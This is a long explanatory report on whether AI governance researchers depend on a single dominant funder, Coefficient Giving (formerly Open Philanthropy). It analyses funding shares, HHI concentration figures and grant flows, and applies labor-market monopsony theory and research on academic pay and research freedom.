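# Single-funder labor markets and career dependence among AI governance researchers

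## Who pays AI governance researchers, and what does career dependence mean?

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should direct and constrain artificial intelligence. Much of it happens at nonprofits that depend on grants, and one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), supplies a large share of the money. Critics compare this to a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. They say it makes researchers cautious about disagreeing with the funder and narrows what the field works on. Whether they are right depends partly on who employs these researchers and where the employers get their money.

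### The work and the employers

An AI governance researcher might draft rules for reporting AI accidents, study whether a government could enforce limits on the export of AI chips, or brief a legislator's staff on a bill. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defined the field broadly, as covering the "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions (not just governments)" that will affect what AI does to society. The post also distinguished research, which aims to work out what good governance would be, from practice, which aims to get companies and governments to adopt it.

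Four kinds of employer hire AI governance researchers. Think tanks and other nonprofits range from specialist groups such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) to established Washington institutions with an AI program, such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Universities have research centers such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI companies have policy teams. Some governments, including those of Britain and the United States, run institutes that test AI models and advise officials.

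Companies pay their staff from revenue and investment, and governments pay theirs from taxes. The nonprofits and many of the university centers need donors, so the worry about a single funder mostly concerns them. Government work is a less secure alternative than it may look. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, observed that the American and British institutes have struggled to keep their people, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

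"AI governance" also covers work with quite different funders. Humanity AI, an initiative of ten philanthropies, offers $10 million through its *Open Call for Proposals* for American projects in which workers, students, artists and other communities shape how AI is "built, governed, and used". A labor organizer who applies is doing AI governance in the ordinary sense of the term and may never deal with Coefficient.

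The complaint about a single funder concerns a narrower field, the study of catastrophic risks from very advanced systems. Open Philanthropy said in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on "transformative AI", meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Any measurement of funding concentration has to start by choosing one of these fields, and funding will look far less concentrated in the wider one.

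### Coefficient Giving and the donors behind it

The money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In 2011 they started a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their fortune. Most people advised them to follow their passions, but that "didn't get us very far", they write in *Our Story*. They turned to GiveWell, an organization that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar.

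That partnership has changed its name and legal form several times. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It separated from GiveWell in 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It now has more than 150 staff.

Good Ventures never built its own staff. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna explained that the couple wanted the research and grant recommendations to be "shared infrastructure" that other donors could use too. Coefficient Giving is therefore a separate organization that does for Good Ventures what program officers do inside an ordinary foundation. Its *Who We Are* uses the phrase "outsourced foundation staff".

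Coefficient and Good Ventures are legally separate but closely linked. Tuna chairs Coefficient, and the tax filings that Grantable reproduces list her as president of Good Ventures.

The donors and the grantmakers (the people who decide on or recommend grants) have different jobs. Tuna says the people who know a cause best set its direction, and she accepts this even where their choices feel less intuitive to her. The donors have more say over the pace of giving. In November 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion for global health, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) attributed the faster giving primarily to "Dustin and Cari's wish". An AI governance think tank depends on both a grantmaker's judgment of its work and the couple's decisions about how fast to spend.

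Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to show that it works for many donors. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) acknowledges that outsiders had treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, which it calls "a fair assumption given where we started, but not quite true anymore". Coefficient's former programs are now funds that any large donor can join. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) supports the claim that it has changed, reporting over $1 billion in funding for 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

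For AI governance researchers it has probably mattered less than those figures suggest. When the new name appeared, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over the previous two years, mostly for global health. Besides, a second donor who gives through Coefficient adds a second fortune and leaves the same grantmakers in charge of recommending where it goes. (Coefficient does offer some donors a menu of grants from which they make their own choices.)

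Coefficient is a funder with its own goals, though people often equate it with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of the field's funders and researchers came out of EA, and Coefficient's founders and early staff were sympathetic to it, as TNW noted, but nobody has to join anything to receive a grant. Berger defends the movement's aim and says of its name, "It definitely has a lot of baggage at this point."

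The funding continues under the new name. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum version of the name announcement, states that the team responsible for EA community work would keep the same members and tasks. Researchers therefore often share acquaintances with the funder that pays them, which matters in a field where people get jobs partly through references.

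### From the fortune to a contract

A grant to IAPS shows how the money reaches a salary.

Good Ventures, which holds the money, does not accept unsolicited requests and refers applicants to its advisers. It reported that in 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, and around $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation. A think tank that fails to persuade the grantmakers has, in practice, no other way to get money from Good Ventures.

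A grantmaker at Coefficient assesses the application. *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline, gave the usual grant size as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It invited individuals as well as organizations to apply, so some researchers hold grants in their own names, with no employer between them and the funder.

If the grantmaker is convinced, Coefficient recommends a grant. The 2025 grant to IAPS, which was well above the usual range, was $11,510,081 over two years, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. It followed support in April 2024. The grant was for "general support", so IAPS could spend the money as it judged best and did not have to deliver a particular study.

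IAPS then uses the grant, about $5.75 million a year, to hire people. At an assumed $200,000 a year per employee, including taxes, benefits and office space, it would pay for 28 people. Their contracts are with IAPS, not Coefficient, and they report to a manager at IAPS. A junior researcher may never meet a grantmaker.

When a two-year grant runs out, the director must persuade the same grantmakers again to get another. A researcher's job is about as secure as that renewal, except to the extent that IAPS can raise money elsewhere.

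General support keeps the funder at some distance from individual researchers, and Berger has argued for this kind of distance. In the 2025 letter, he warned colleagues against the habit of thinking that a funder has all the answers and can fit its grantees into its own plan, "almost like subcontractors". With other grants, the funder chooses the researcher as well as the institution. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post listed 37 grants since 2015 with at least some AI governance purpose, and several are labeled with a researcher's name, such as CNAS "for Scharre" and RAND "for Lohn".

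Coefficient also has some influence on what grantees pay, because employers that depend on grants can only raise salaries if their grants increase. In the same letter, Berger wrote that Coefficient competes for staff with AI companies, where some of the people it tries to recruit could earn "millions of dollars a year". Berger also wrote that Coefficient was considering changes to make its own pay more competitive and expected to help others in the AI safety ecosystem do the same.

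### Changing employer without changing funder

In most occupations, a person who falls out with an employer can go to a rival that gets its money from somewhere else. The 2020 list shows why this may fail in AI governance. Besides CNAS, CSET and RAND, it includes the Wilson Center and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, centers at Stanford and Oxford, and OpenAI, an AI company that received a grant in 2017. These institutions have separate directors and compete for the same staff. But a researcher could spend ten years moving among them, changing boss, colleagues and city each time, and some of the money at every institution would still come from the same funder.

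The list shows, for example, that the political scientist Allan Dafoe changed employers but kept the same funder. Open Philanthropy made a grant to Yale for his work in 2017. In 2018 it funded his work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, and in 2020 it funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, the group he led there.

Funding that follows a researcher from one university to another makes the researcher less dependent on both, since neither can use the project as leverage, but it shifts that dependence to the funder.

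Open Philanthropy's money also reaches people before their first job, through scholarships and several grants to 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them work at companies and government institutes, so the funder also helps train people whose salaries it does not later pay.

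Even people who leave a job at the funder may still do work that it funds. Three of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025, which Berger took as a good sign in his letter. He wrote that more places could now host such work, naming the research groups Forethought and METR, and he was glad "that we can support it in some cases".

A grant to an employer is weak evidence about any one person's position, however. RAND has big government contracts and would survive the loss of every philanthropic grant for AI, though its AI team might not. A small nonprofit that gets most of its budget from Coefficient would probably close without that money. A researcher's dependence on a funder rests on the share of the employer's money for that kind of work that comes from the funder, and a list of grants does not show that share.

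### Monopsony, career dependence and three separate claims

A monopsony is a market with one buyer, or one buyer so large that the sellers have few alternatives. In a labor market the workers are the sellers, and the textbook example is a town with a single mine. A miner there can refuse the wage on offer only by giving up mining or moving away. The mine's owner has this power because the miners have nowhere else to sell their labor, and doesn't need to collude with anyone or wish them ill to have it.

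AI governance loosely fits the model of a labor market with a single employer. Coefficient mostly funds separately run organizations, which decide for themselves whom to hire. These organizations share a funder, but there are also jobs at AI companies and in government.

A researcher is career-dependent when their next job, grant or reference is likely to come from people the same funder pays. The term doesn't imply that anyone has behaved badly. A tenured professor with one Coefficient grant is slightly dependent, because the university will keep paying their salary if the grant ends. A 26-year-old who went from a training program to a fellowship to a one-year contract at a think tank, all funded by the same source, is highly dependent, because nearly everyone who could vouch for their work also depends on that funder.

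Arguments about career dependence among AI governance researchers tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a single funder supplies most of the money. The second is that researchers hold back views or avoid topics because they expect to suffer for them. The third and most serious is that the funder actually withdraws or withholds money because someone disagreed with it.

Claims about dependence, fear and punishment need different kinds of evidence. Grant records and employers' budgets can settle the claim about dependence, at least roughly. Surveys and researchers' writing about themselves can provide evidence of fear. Establishing punishment requires a case in which someone dissented and then lost support, plus some reason to think the dissent was the cause. The cause is hard to establish because a grant may also end when the work is weak or the funder's strategy changes, and an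 applicant who sees only the refusal can seldom tell whether the reason was one of these or resentment.

Researchers can depend on a funder that never punishes criticism. A funder might account for nine-tenths of a market and still renew its harshest critics' grants every year. Researchers can still be afraid to criticize it, because they can't check in advance how it will react to a hostile paper, and someone with no other likely source of income will avoid even a small risk of losing this one.

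Researchers can also be harmed without any decision by the funder. Suppose a think tank's director cuts a critical passage from a report a month before the renewal application is due. The author has suffered for disagreeing, though nobody at Coefficient asked for the cut or will ever hear of it.

The absence of known punishments is weak evidence that a funder tolerates criticism. If researchers censor themselves thoroughly, even a vindictive funder will have few critics to punish. The informative cases are those in which someone publicly criticized the funder while depending on its money.

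## How concentrated is the funding, and is it a monopsony?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money that the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave away in 2025. That share comes from adding up the table in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a platform where donors fund AI safety projects, updates the bulletin regularly, and the figures here are as of November 1, 2026. They also cover technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, so 72% is only a rough estimate of how concentrated funding is for governance researchers.

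### Adding up the funders

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
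| All others | $32M | 6% | $138M | 7% |
| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. Five equal buyers give an HHI of 2,000, and a single buyer gives 10,000. The HHI for 2025 is near 5,400. Coefficient's share contributes about 5,220 points, Longview's contributes 112, and all the others together contribute fewer than 80. The forecasts for 2026 give an HHI of about 3,300.

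American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. They use this threshold to judge mergers, along with how much a merger would raise the index, so it is only a yardstick here. The HHI for the funding is far above 1,800 in both years. Any buyer with 43% of a market pushes the HHI above the threshold, however the others divide the rest, because 43 squared is 1,849.

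A stricter threshold might suit a market for researchers. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 10* notes that competition problems may start at lower concentration in labor markets, partly because matching people to jobs leaves fewer employers competing for any one worker.

### How far the totals can be trusted

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes many of its figures as "best guesses based on public info", and these can be rough, as with Longview. An earlier edition estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the rise in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed.

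The fall in concentration depends most on the forecast of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In June the foundation said it was finalizing AI grants, but by November 1 it hadn't published a list of them. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

Some gaps in the table make Coefficient look more dominant than it was. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share drops to 70%. Including the $7 million given that year by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also makes grants, would lower the share by about another percentage point. The table also omits foundations from outside the AI safety world, but at least one gives very little. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025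 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings of scientists on AI risk.

Other errors make Coefficient look smaller than it is. The $409 million comes from its public grant lists, which leave out some large grants. The 2026 lists, for example, omit a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research group. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It counts biosecurity separately. The SFF's row also includes money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of that year's grants at 86%.

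The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, which the table counts separately.

Listing organizations separately can also hide a shared donor. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled funder. Nearly all of Coefficient's $1 billion also comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Counting these three sums as one funder's money gives them about 56% of the expected 2026 total and raises the HHI to around 3,500.

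These corrections are small next to the effect of leaving out companies, governments and universities. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the SFF about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, about $4 million. Open Philanthropy's share of those three funders' total was 57%, but it falls to 37% when the overview's estimates of $32 million for safety teams inside companies and $11 million for university research are included. Company spending is certainly above zero, but estimates of it depend on guesses about how many employees count as safety staff.

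### What is known about governance alone

None of these totals separates governance from technical work. Manifund's grant database, Trace, comes closest because users can break its funding down by cause, according to *Announcing Trace*. It covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong, so a governance share computed from them would be another rough guess.

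In a call for AI governance proposals, which the funding-listings site Granted AI reposted, Coefficient Giving mentions more than 20 other philanthropists who might fund a strong application. It says that each gives "far less to this issue each year than Coefficient Giving" and that they usually want to fund only a narrow subset of what it recommends. This is good evidence that Coefficient dominates AI governance funding, because a funder recruiting applicants has no obvious reason to understate the alternatives.

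Coefficient Giving also plans to spend more on governance. It expects each new grantmaker on a new team to direct tens of millions of dollars a year, according to its job advertisement *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Three or four of these grantmakers could easily give away more than the SFF does in total.

Counts of people show a more varied field than counts of grants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500 people worked full-time on the non-technical side of AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. Its table puts 85 of them at the European Union's AI Office and the British and American AI institutes, and 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even if Coefficient paid for every other job in the table, it would be paying for at most 79% of them. (Fifteen of those jobs are at Open Philanthropy itself.)

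That ceiling is unreliable because the table omits RAND, IAPS and CNAS, which have all received the funder's money, and counts people whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on anything specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

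### The share of payroll that leads back to one funder

The number of employers is a poor measure of how dependent researchers are on a single funder. The amount of money given to AI safety isn't much better, because a technical lab may spend much of its grant on computing power, while a policy think tank spends most of its budget on people.

A better measure is the share of the field's payroll that one funder supplies. The funder's contribution at each employer is what that employer pays its AI governance researchers multiplied by the fraction of that money the funder supplies. The share is the sum of these contributions divided by what all the employers together pay such researchers.

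Suppose ten think tanks each employ ten researchers at the same salary. The market looks competitive when measured by employer, with an HHI of 1,000. But eight of the ten get three-quarters of their money from one funder, and the other two get none from it, so that funder pays for 60% of the total payroll. A researcher at one of the eight has nine other possible employers, but only two that don't take the funder's money.

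Payroll share also accounts for people who work in one organization but are paid by another. Horizon, a fellowship program that Good Ventures has funded, places people in government offices and think tanks. A count by workplace would treat a Horizon fellow in a congressional office as a government employee.

Calculating how concentrated the funding is would require every employer's budget, and few of the published numbers are complete enough. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the largest specialist employers, reports that "the majority of our funding has come from Open Philanthropy", though that could mean 51% or 95%. It names the SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund among its other main funders.

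Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and supplies data to policymakers, gives far more detail. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, and Coefficient gave $47.8 million of the total of about $50.1 million, or 96%. The next largest donor, Tallinn, gave about $1.2 million, counting the SFF's grants with his own. Epoch also sells work to companies and governments, including Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office, and doesn't list what they pay, so Coefficient's share of its total income must be lower than 96%. But Epoch states that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so Coefficient almost certainly provides at least half of its income.

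Grant lists show how much the funder gave RAND, CSET, IAPS and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, but not the rest of their budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* grant list shows $5.4 million for the Oxford initiative. That is trivial compared with the university's budget, but it may pay for most of the initiative's staff.

### Could another funder take over?

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a small global health fund, has proposed a test that needs less data. He asks whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped funding it. He thinks the answer is no for many of the organizations that Coefficient supports across all its causes. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his business could gain if donors spread their money more widely, but his test can still be tried on individual grantees.

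GovAI might be able to replace its Open Philanthropy funding. Open Philanthropy granted it $3.0 million in February 2025, and the SFF granted it $756,000 that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. To cover both amounts, the SFF would have had to give GovAI five times as much, or about 11% of everything it gave in 2025, which would be unusual but possible. Longview could have covered the $3.0 million with 5% of its giving.

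Epoch would find it harder to replace Coefficient's funding. Coefficient's latest renewal is worth $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year, which is more than a third of what the SFF expects to give to all its grantees in 2026. The renewal is meant to let Epoch roughly triple its capacity, and fewer funders could support it at that size if Coefficient stopped.

A funder with enough money to step in may be unwilling or hard to reach. Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered. Longview had no open call in November 2026. The SFF, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund (the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) do take applications, but the Transformative AI Fund's grants rarely exceed $300,000, which might pay for one or two researchers for a year.

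The OpenAI Foundation has enough money to be an alternative funder, but it is an awkward substitute. It doesn't take applications for AI safety work, and its AI program concentrates on biological and cyber threats, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. A think tank that proposes rules for OpenAI would also have good reason to hesitate before depending on a foundation whose wealth is OpenAI stock.

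Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, explained why good organizations can still have funding gaps in a reply to a reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). One reason he gave was that they were trying to diversify their funders, "and non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

Lewars's test is also much easier for one grantee to pass than for all of them at once. If Coefficient dropped only GovAI, several funders could fill the gap, but if it left the field, its grantees would all be trying to replace $409 million from funders who gave a total of $157 million in 2025. The other funders are forecast to have $852 million in 2026, against Coefficient's $1 billion, but they already plan to spend it. A researcher whose employer loses a grant over a disagreement faces the easier case, provided other funders don't treat Coefficient's refusal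 as a bad sign.

### The dispute over 95%

A much higher figure, 95%, sometimes comes up in arguments about concentration, but it measures the share of the money Open Philanthropy influenced that came from Good Ventures. The figure comes from an online exchange in late 2024 between Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong.

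Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, and that in the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks. Habryka replied that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced and probably would continue to. Muehlhauser answered that this was untrue, "including specifically for my team", but gave no percentage of his own.

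They were partly counting different things. Habryka thought a grant shouldn't count as Open Philanthropy's influence if the donor would have made it anyway. He gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for one pooled fund and estimated that this represented about $10 million a year from other donors. Good Ventures was giving around $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so three such funds would bring the outside share to about 5%. He offered to bet that Good Ventures' true share was above 90% across the whole organization, but conceded that it could be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less about.

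So there was less disagreement about AI governance than the 95% suggests. For the whole organization, Coefficient's later accounts support Muehlhauser's position by a simple count of dollars, because outside donors supplied about a fifth of its 2025 funding. Habryka's discount for grants that would have happened anyway could still make that share much smaller, and nobody can observe what those donors would otherwise have done.

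If outside donors supply much of the money for AI governance, a think tank that lost Good Ventures' funding could continue on their grants, though it would still need Coefficient's recommendation. Muehlhauser pointed out that these donors remain independent and decline most of the recommendations they receive. This makes them less like extensions of Coefficient, but also less dependable as replacements for Good Ventures.

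### Where the word "monopsony" fits

"Monopsony" is a reasonable description of the funding for small nonprofits that study how to govern very advanced AI, though strictly speaking Coefficient is a dominant buyer alongside smaller ones. These nonprofits depend on donations, and Coefficient gives far more to this work than any other donor. In the few budgets that are public, it covers most of the organization's costs. A well-regarded group with a budget of $3 million can probably survive on grants from smaller funders, but Coefficient is close to the only buyer for one that needs $20 million a year.

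The word "monopsony" fits less well for universities and large research institutions, which have other income and can sometimes move people to other work. It doesn't fit companies or governments at all.

AI governance in the wide sense is not a monopsony, because researchers can apply to Humanity AI or to an ordinary university research council. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as a subject on Google Scholar grew from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, and many of them probably work in this wider field. How easily a specialist in catastrophic risk could move there depends on whether employers in that field value the same skills.

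## What does economic theory predict about pay, topics and dissent?

Economists who study monopsony judge an employer's power by how easily its workers could leave, so a large share of the money doesn't by itself give a funder power over researchers. Joan Robinson brought the word "monopsony" into economics in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Alan Manning's *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) opens with the question of what happens if an employer cuts wages by one cent. Every worker would leave at once in a perfectly competitive market, but in most real jobs nearly everyone would stay.

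The labor-supply elasticity measures an employer's power over wages. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a review of the research, gives the example of an elasticity of 2, at which an employer that cut wages by 10% would lose 20% of its workforce. The review also distinguishes power from size, since a very large employer can have little power and a small one may have plenty, depending on whether workers see other jobs as close substitutes. We therefore can't infer the elasticity from Coefficient's share of the funding.

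### The wage formula

In the standard model, an employer that sets one wage for everybody and wants the largest profit will choose

wage = value of the worker's output × e/(1 + e)

where e is the elasticity and the value of output is what one more worker would add to the employer's revenue.

The formula comes from the cost of hiring one more person. Suppose a think tank employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, and e is 4. To attract one more, which is 1% more staff, it has to raise pay by 0.25%, or $250. Everyone else gets the raise too, so the new hire costs about $125,000. The think tank stops hiring when another researcher's work is worth less than that, and at that point the wage is 80% of what the work is worth. If e is 1.5, the raise is about $667 each and the new hire costs about $167,000, so the wage is 60% of what the work is worth.

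Most of the elasticity estimates that Caldwell and colleagues collected lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2, at which the formula gives two-thirds. Governments can have wage-setting power too. When a Mexican federal program randomized the wages it offered to recruits, their responses implied an elasticity of 2.15. Elasticity is higher in the long run because people need time to find other jobs. One comparison in the review puts it at 4 to 6 in the long run and 1 to 2 in the short run, which is the relevant range for a researcher whose contract ends in three months.

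No estimate of labor supply elasticity seems to exist for AI governance researchers, and it would depend on who counts as the employer. Robinson wrote of labor supply that is "imperfectly elastic to the unit of control", which here could be a single think tank or its funder. The elasticity may be high for a single think tank, since similar think tanks nearby want the same people. It must be lower for the funder, because leaving the funder means giving up the jobs at all the think tanks it supports.

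But the funder doesn't set the salaries. A think tank has to match a rival's offer even when the same grantmaker funds both, unless the grantmaker refuses to cover the higher salary. For this reason alone, the formula is a doubtful guide to pay in the field.

### Taking the advantage as control

An employer with power over its workers can use it to do more than keep pay low. In the model Caldwell and colleagues describe, the employer marks down the value of the whole job, including the hours, the surroundings and how much say the worker has.

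Suppose a researcher's work is worth $100,000 a year to an employer, and the researcher would give up $15,000 of salary to choose their own topics. If free choice also makes the work worth $15,000 less to the employer, the researcher could get $85,000 with free choice in a competitive market, or $100,000 without it. If e is 4, the salary and any free choice together need only be worth $80,000 to the researcher, so the salary offer falls to $65,000 with free choice, or $80,000 without it.

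Suppose a researcher in a competitive market earns $85,000 and chooses the topics, a freedom the researcher values at $15,000 a year. If one employer then gains market power, it can choose the topics itself and cut the salary to $80,000. The researcher loses the equivalent of $20,000 a year, but salary data would show only the $5,000 pay cut.

Robinson also showed that an employer that can offer different terms to different groups will give the worst terms to the people least likely to leave. In AI governance these may be the most committed researchers, who think the work is urgent and wouldn't take a better-paid job in another field.

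### Evidence from universities and laboratories

Much of the economic research on monopsony covers warehouse and shop jobs, which differ from research jobs. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Monopsony Power in Higher Education*, used 15 years of data on 1,755 nonprofit American colleges and universities to estimate how much a college has to raise pay when it needs more faculty. They tracked changes in that need using the previous year's student applications. A jump in applications, for example after a good football season, means a college needs more teachers but doesn't make it a more attractive place to work. This matters because a college that becomes a nicer place to work can hire more people without paying more, so a simple comparison of pay and faculty numbers would be misleading.

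The study found an elasticity of about 5 for tenure-track faculty. It was lowest for full professors, at 1.8, and higher for associate professors (3.0) and assistant professors (7.7). If colleges use all the power they have, the wage formula gives pay of 64%, 75% and 89% of what the work is worth, respectively. The study found no significant power over full-time teachers off the tenure track. The overall figure is sensitive to the method. The tenure-track elasticity fell to 1.9 when the estimate used only the part of applications predicted by factors such as the number of local teenagers.

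Large and prestigious universities had the most power. A university's share of local academic jobs did not affect its power, which suggests that academics look for jobs nationally, as AI governance researchers probably do.

A junior researcher on a one-year contract at a think tank is more like a lecturer than a full professor, so these results suggest that an employer would have little power over the researcher's pay. But the lecturers could move between colleges with separate budgets, while a researcher who moves between think tanks may still have the same funder.

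Power over pay and power over speech can also come apart. Full professors are the easiest for a university to underpay, and they are also the people whom tenure protects when they publish something unwelcome. The junior researcher may earn a competitive salary without any such protection. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offer some evidence that security matters. They asked a national sample of academics how various hypothetical grants would change their research, and longer grants made people more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. (Risky research isn't the same thing as criticizing a funder, of course.)

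Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) tested whether researchers accept lower pay for more freedom by comparing the multiple job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists had received. Comparing pay between scientists would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Among offers made to the same person, the jobs that let the biologist do and publish science paid less.

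Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), describe Stern's model, in which pay falls by the value a scientist places on the freedom to publish and rises by the scientist's share of what the research earns the employer. If a biologist values publishing at $30,000 a year, and publishing brings in $40,000 that the biologist and employer split equally, the job with publishing pays $10,000 less, but the biologist is still better off taking it. A low salary at a think tank may therefore reflect the value researchers place on interesting work, and an economist who saw only the salary could mistake this for monopsony.

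Moving established scientists to new topics is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside around $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors. Myers measured how closely the wording of each call matched scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. Scientists who apply for a distant topic show that they consider the chance of funding worth the trouble of switching. Myers also had to allow for competition, since a large award attracts rivals, which deters some scientists from applying.

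Scientists changed topic by about 1% for each 10% increase in expected funding, an elasticity of about 0.1. According to Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), scientists would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, more than any common NIH grant provides. A 30% change isn't dramatic; the American Council on Science and Health gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and methods. Myers wrote in 2019 that these changes fade after four to five years, but the 2024 slides describe them as persistent.

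A sole funder may be able to redirect researchers more easily than Myers's NIH results suggest. The NIH scientists could ignore the call and ask the same agency to fund a project of their own design, so Myers measured what it takes to move people who have a good chance of funding if they stay where they are. A researcher whose only likely funder doesn't support their topic must choose between a new topic and no grant, and may switch for an ordinary salary. Policy researchers also have no laboratory to rebuild when they change subjects, although they may have to rebuild their reputation.

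A funder can also change what a field studies by choosing different people to fund. If it costs millions to get an established scientist to change topics even slightly, a funder that prefers certain topics will usually do better to fund researchers who already share its preferences, or young researchers who have not yet chosen a topic. This can narrow the field even if nobody gives up a view or a project.

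### Why agreeing with the evaluator pays

Because a funder has to decide whose work is good, researchers are under pressure to agree with the funder, even an honest one. The classic model is Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can find it out by working hard, but the boss has only a rough estimate and may never learn the right answer. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, the boss can then check the employee's answer only against that estimate. Paying for answers close to the estimate gives the employee a reason to work, but also a reason to guess what the boss thinks and shade the answer toward it.

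The boss in this model would prefer the truth, but paying for performance that nobody can measure objectively creates the pressure. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up such pay altogether, because it loses some effort but gets more honest answers. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, reach a similar result for supervisors who play favorites, where firms respond by tying pay less closely to performance and using bureaucratic rules to hand out rewards.

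AI governance research comes close to meeting the model's conditions. If a think tank argues in a report that licensing AI developers would prevent a catastrophe, it may be many years before anyone can tell whether the think tank was right. The grantmaker has to judge the report by reading it, and will have their own views on the subject.

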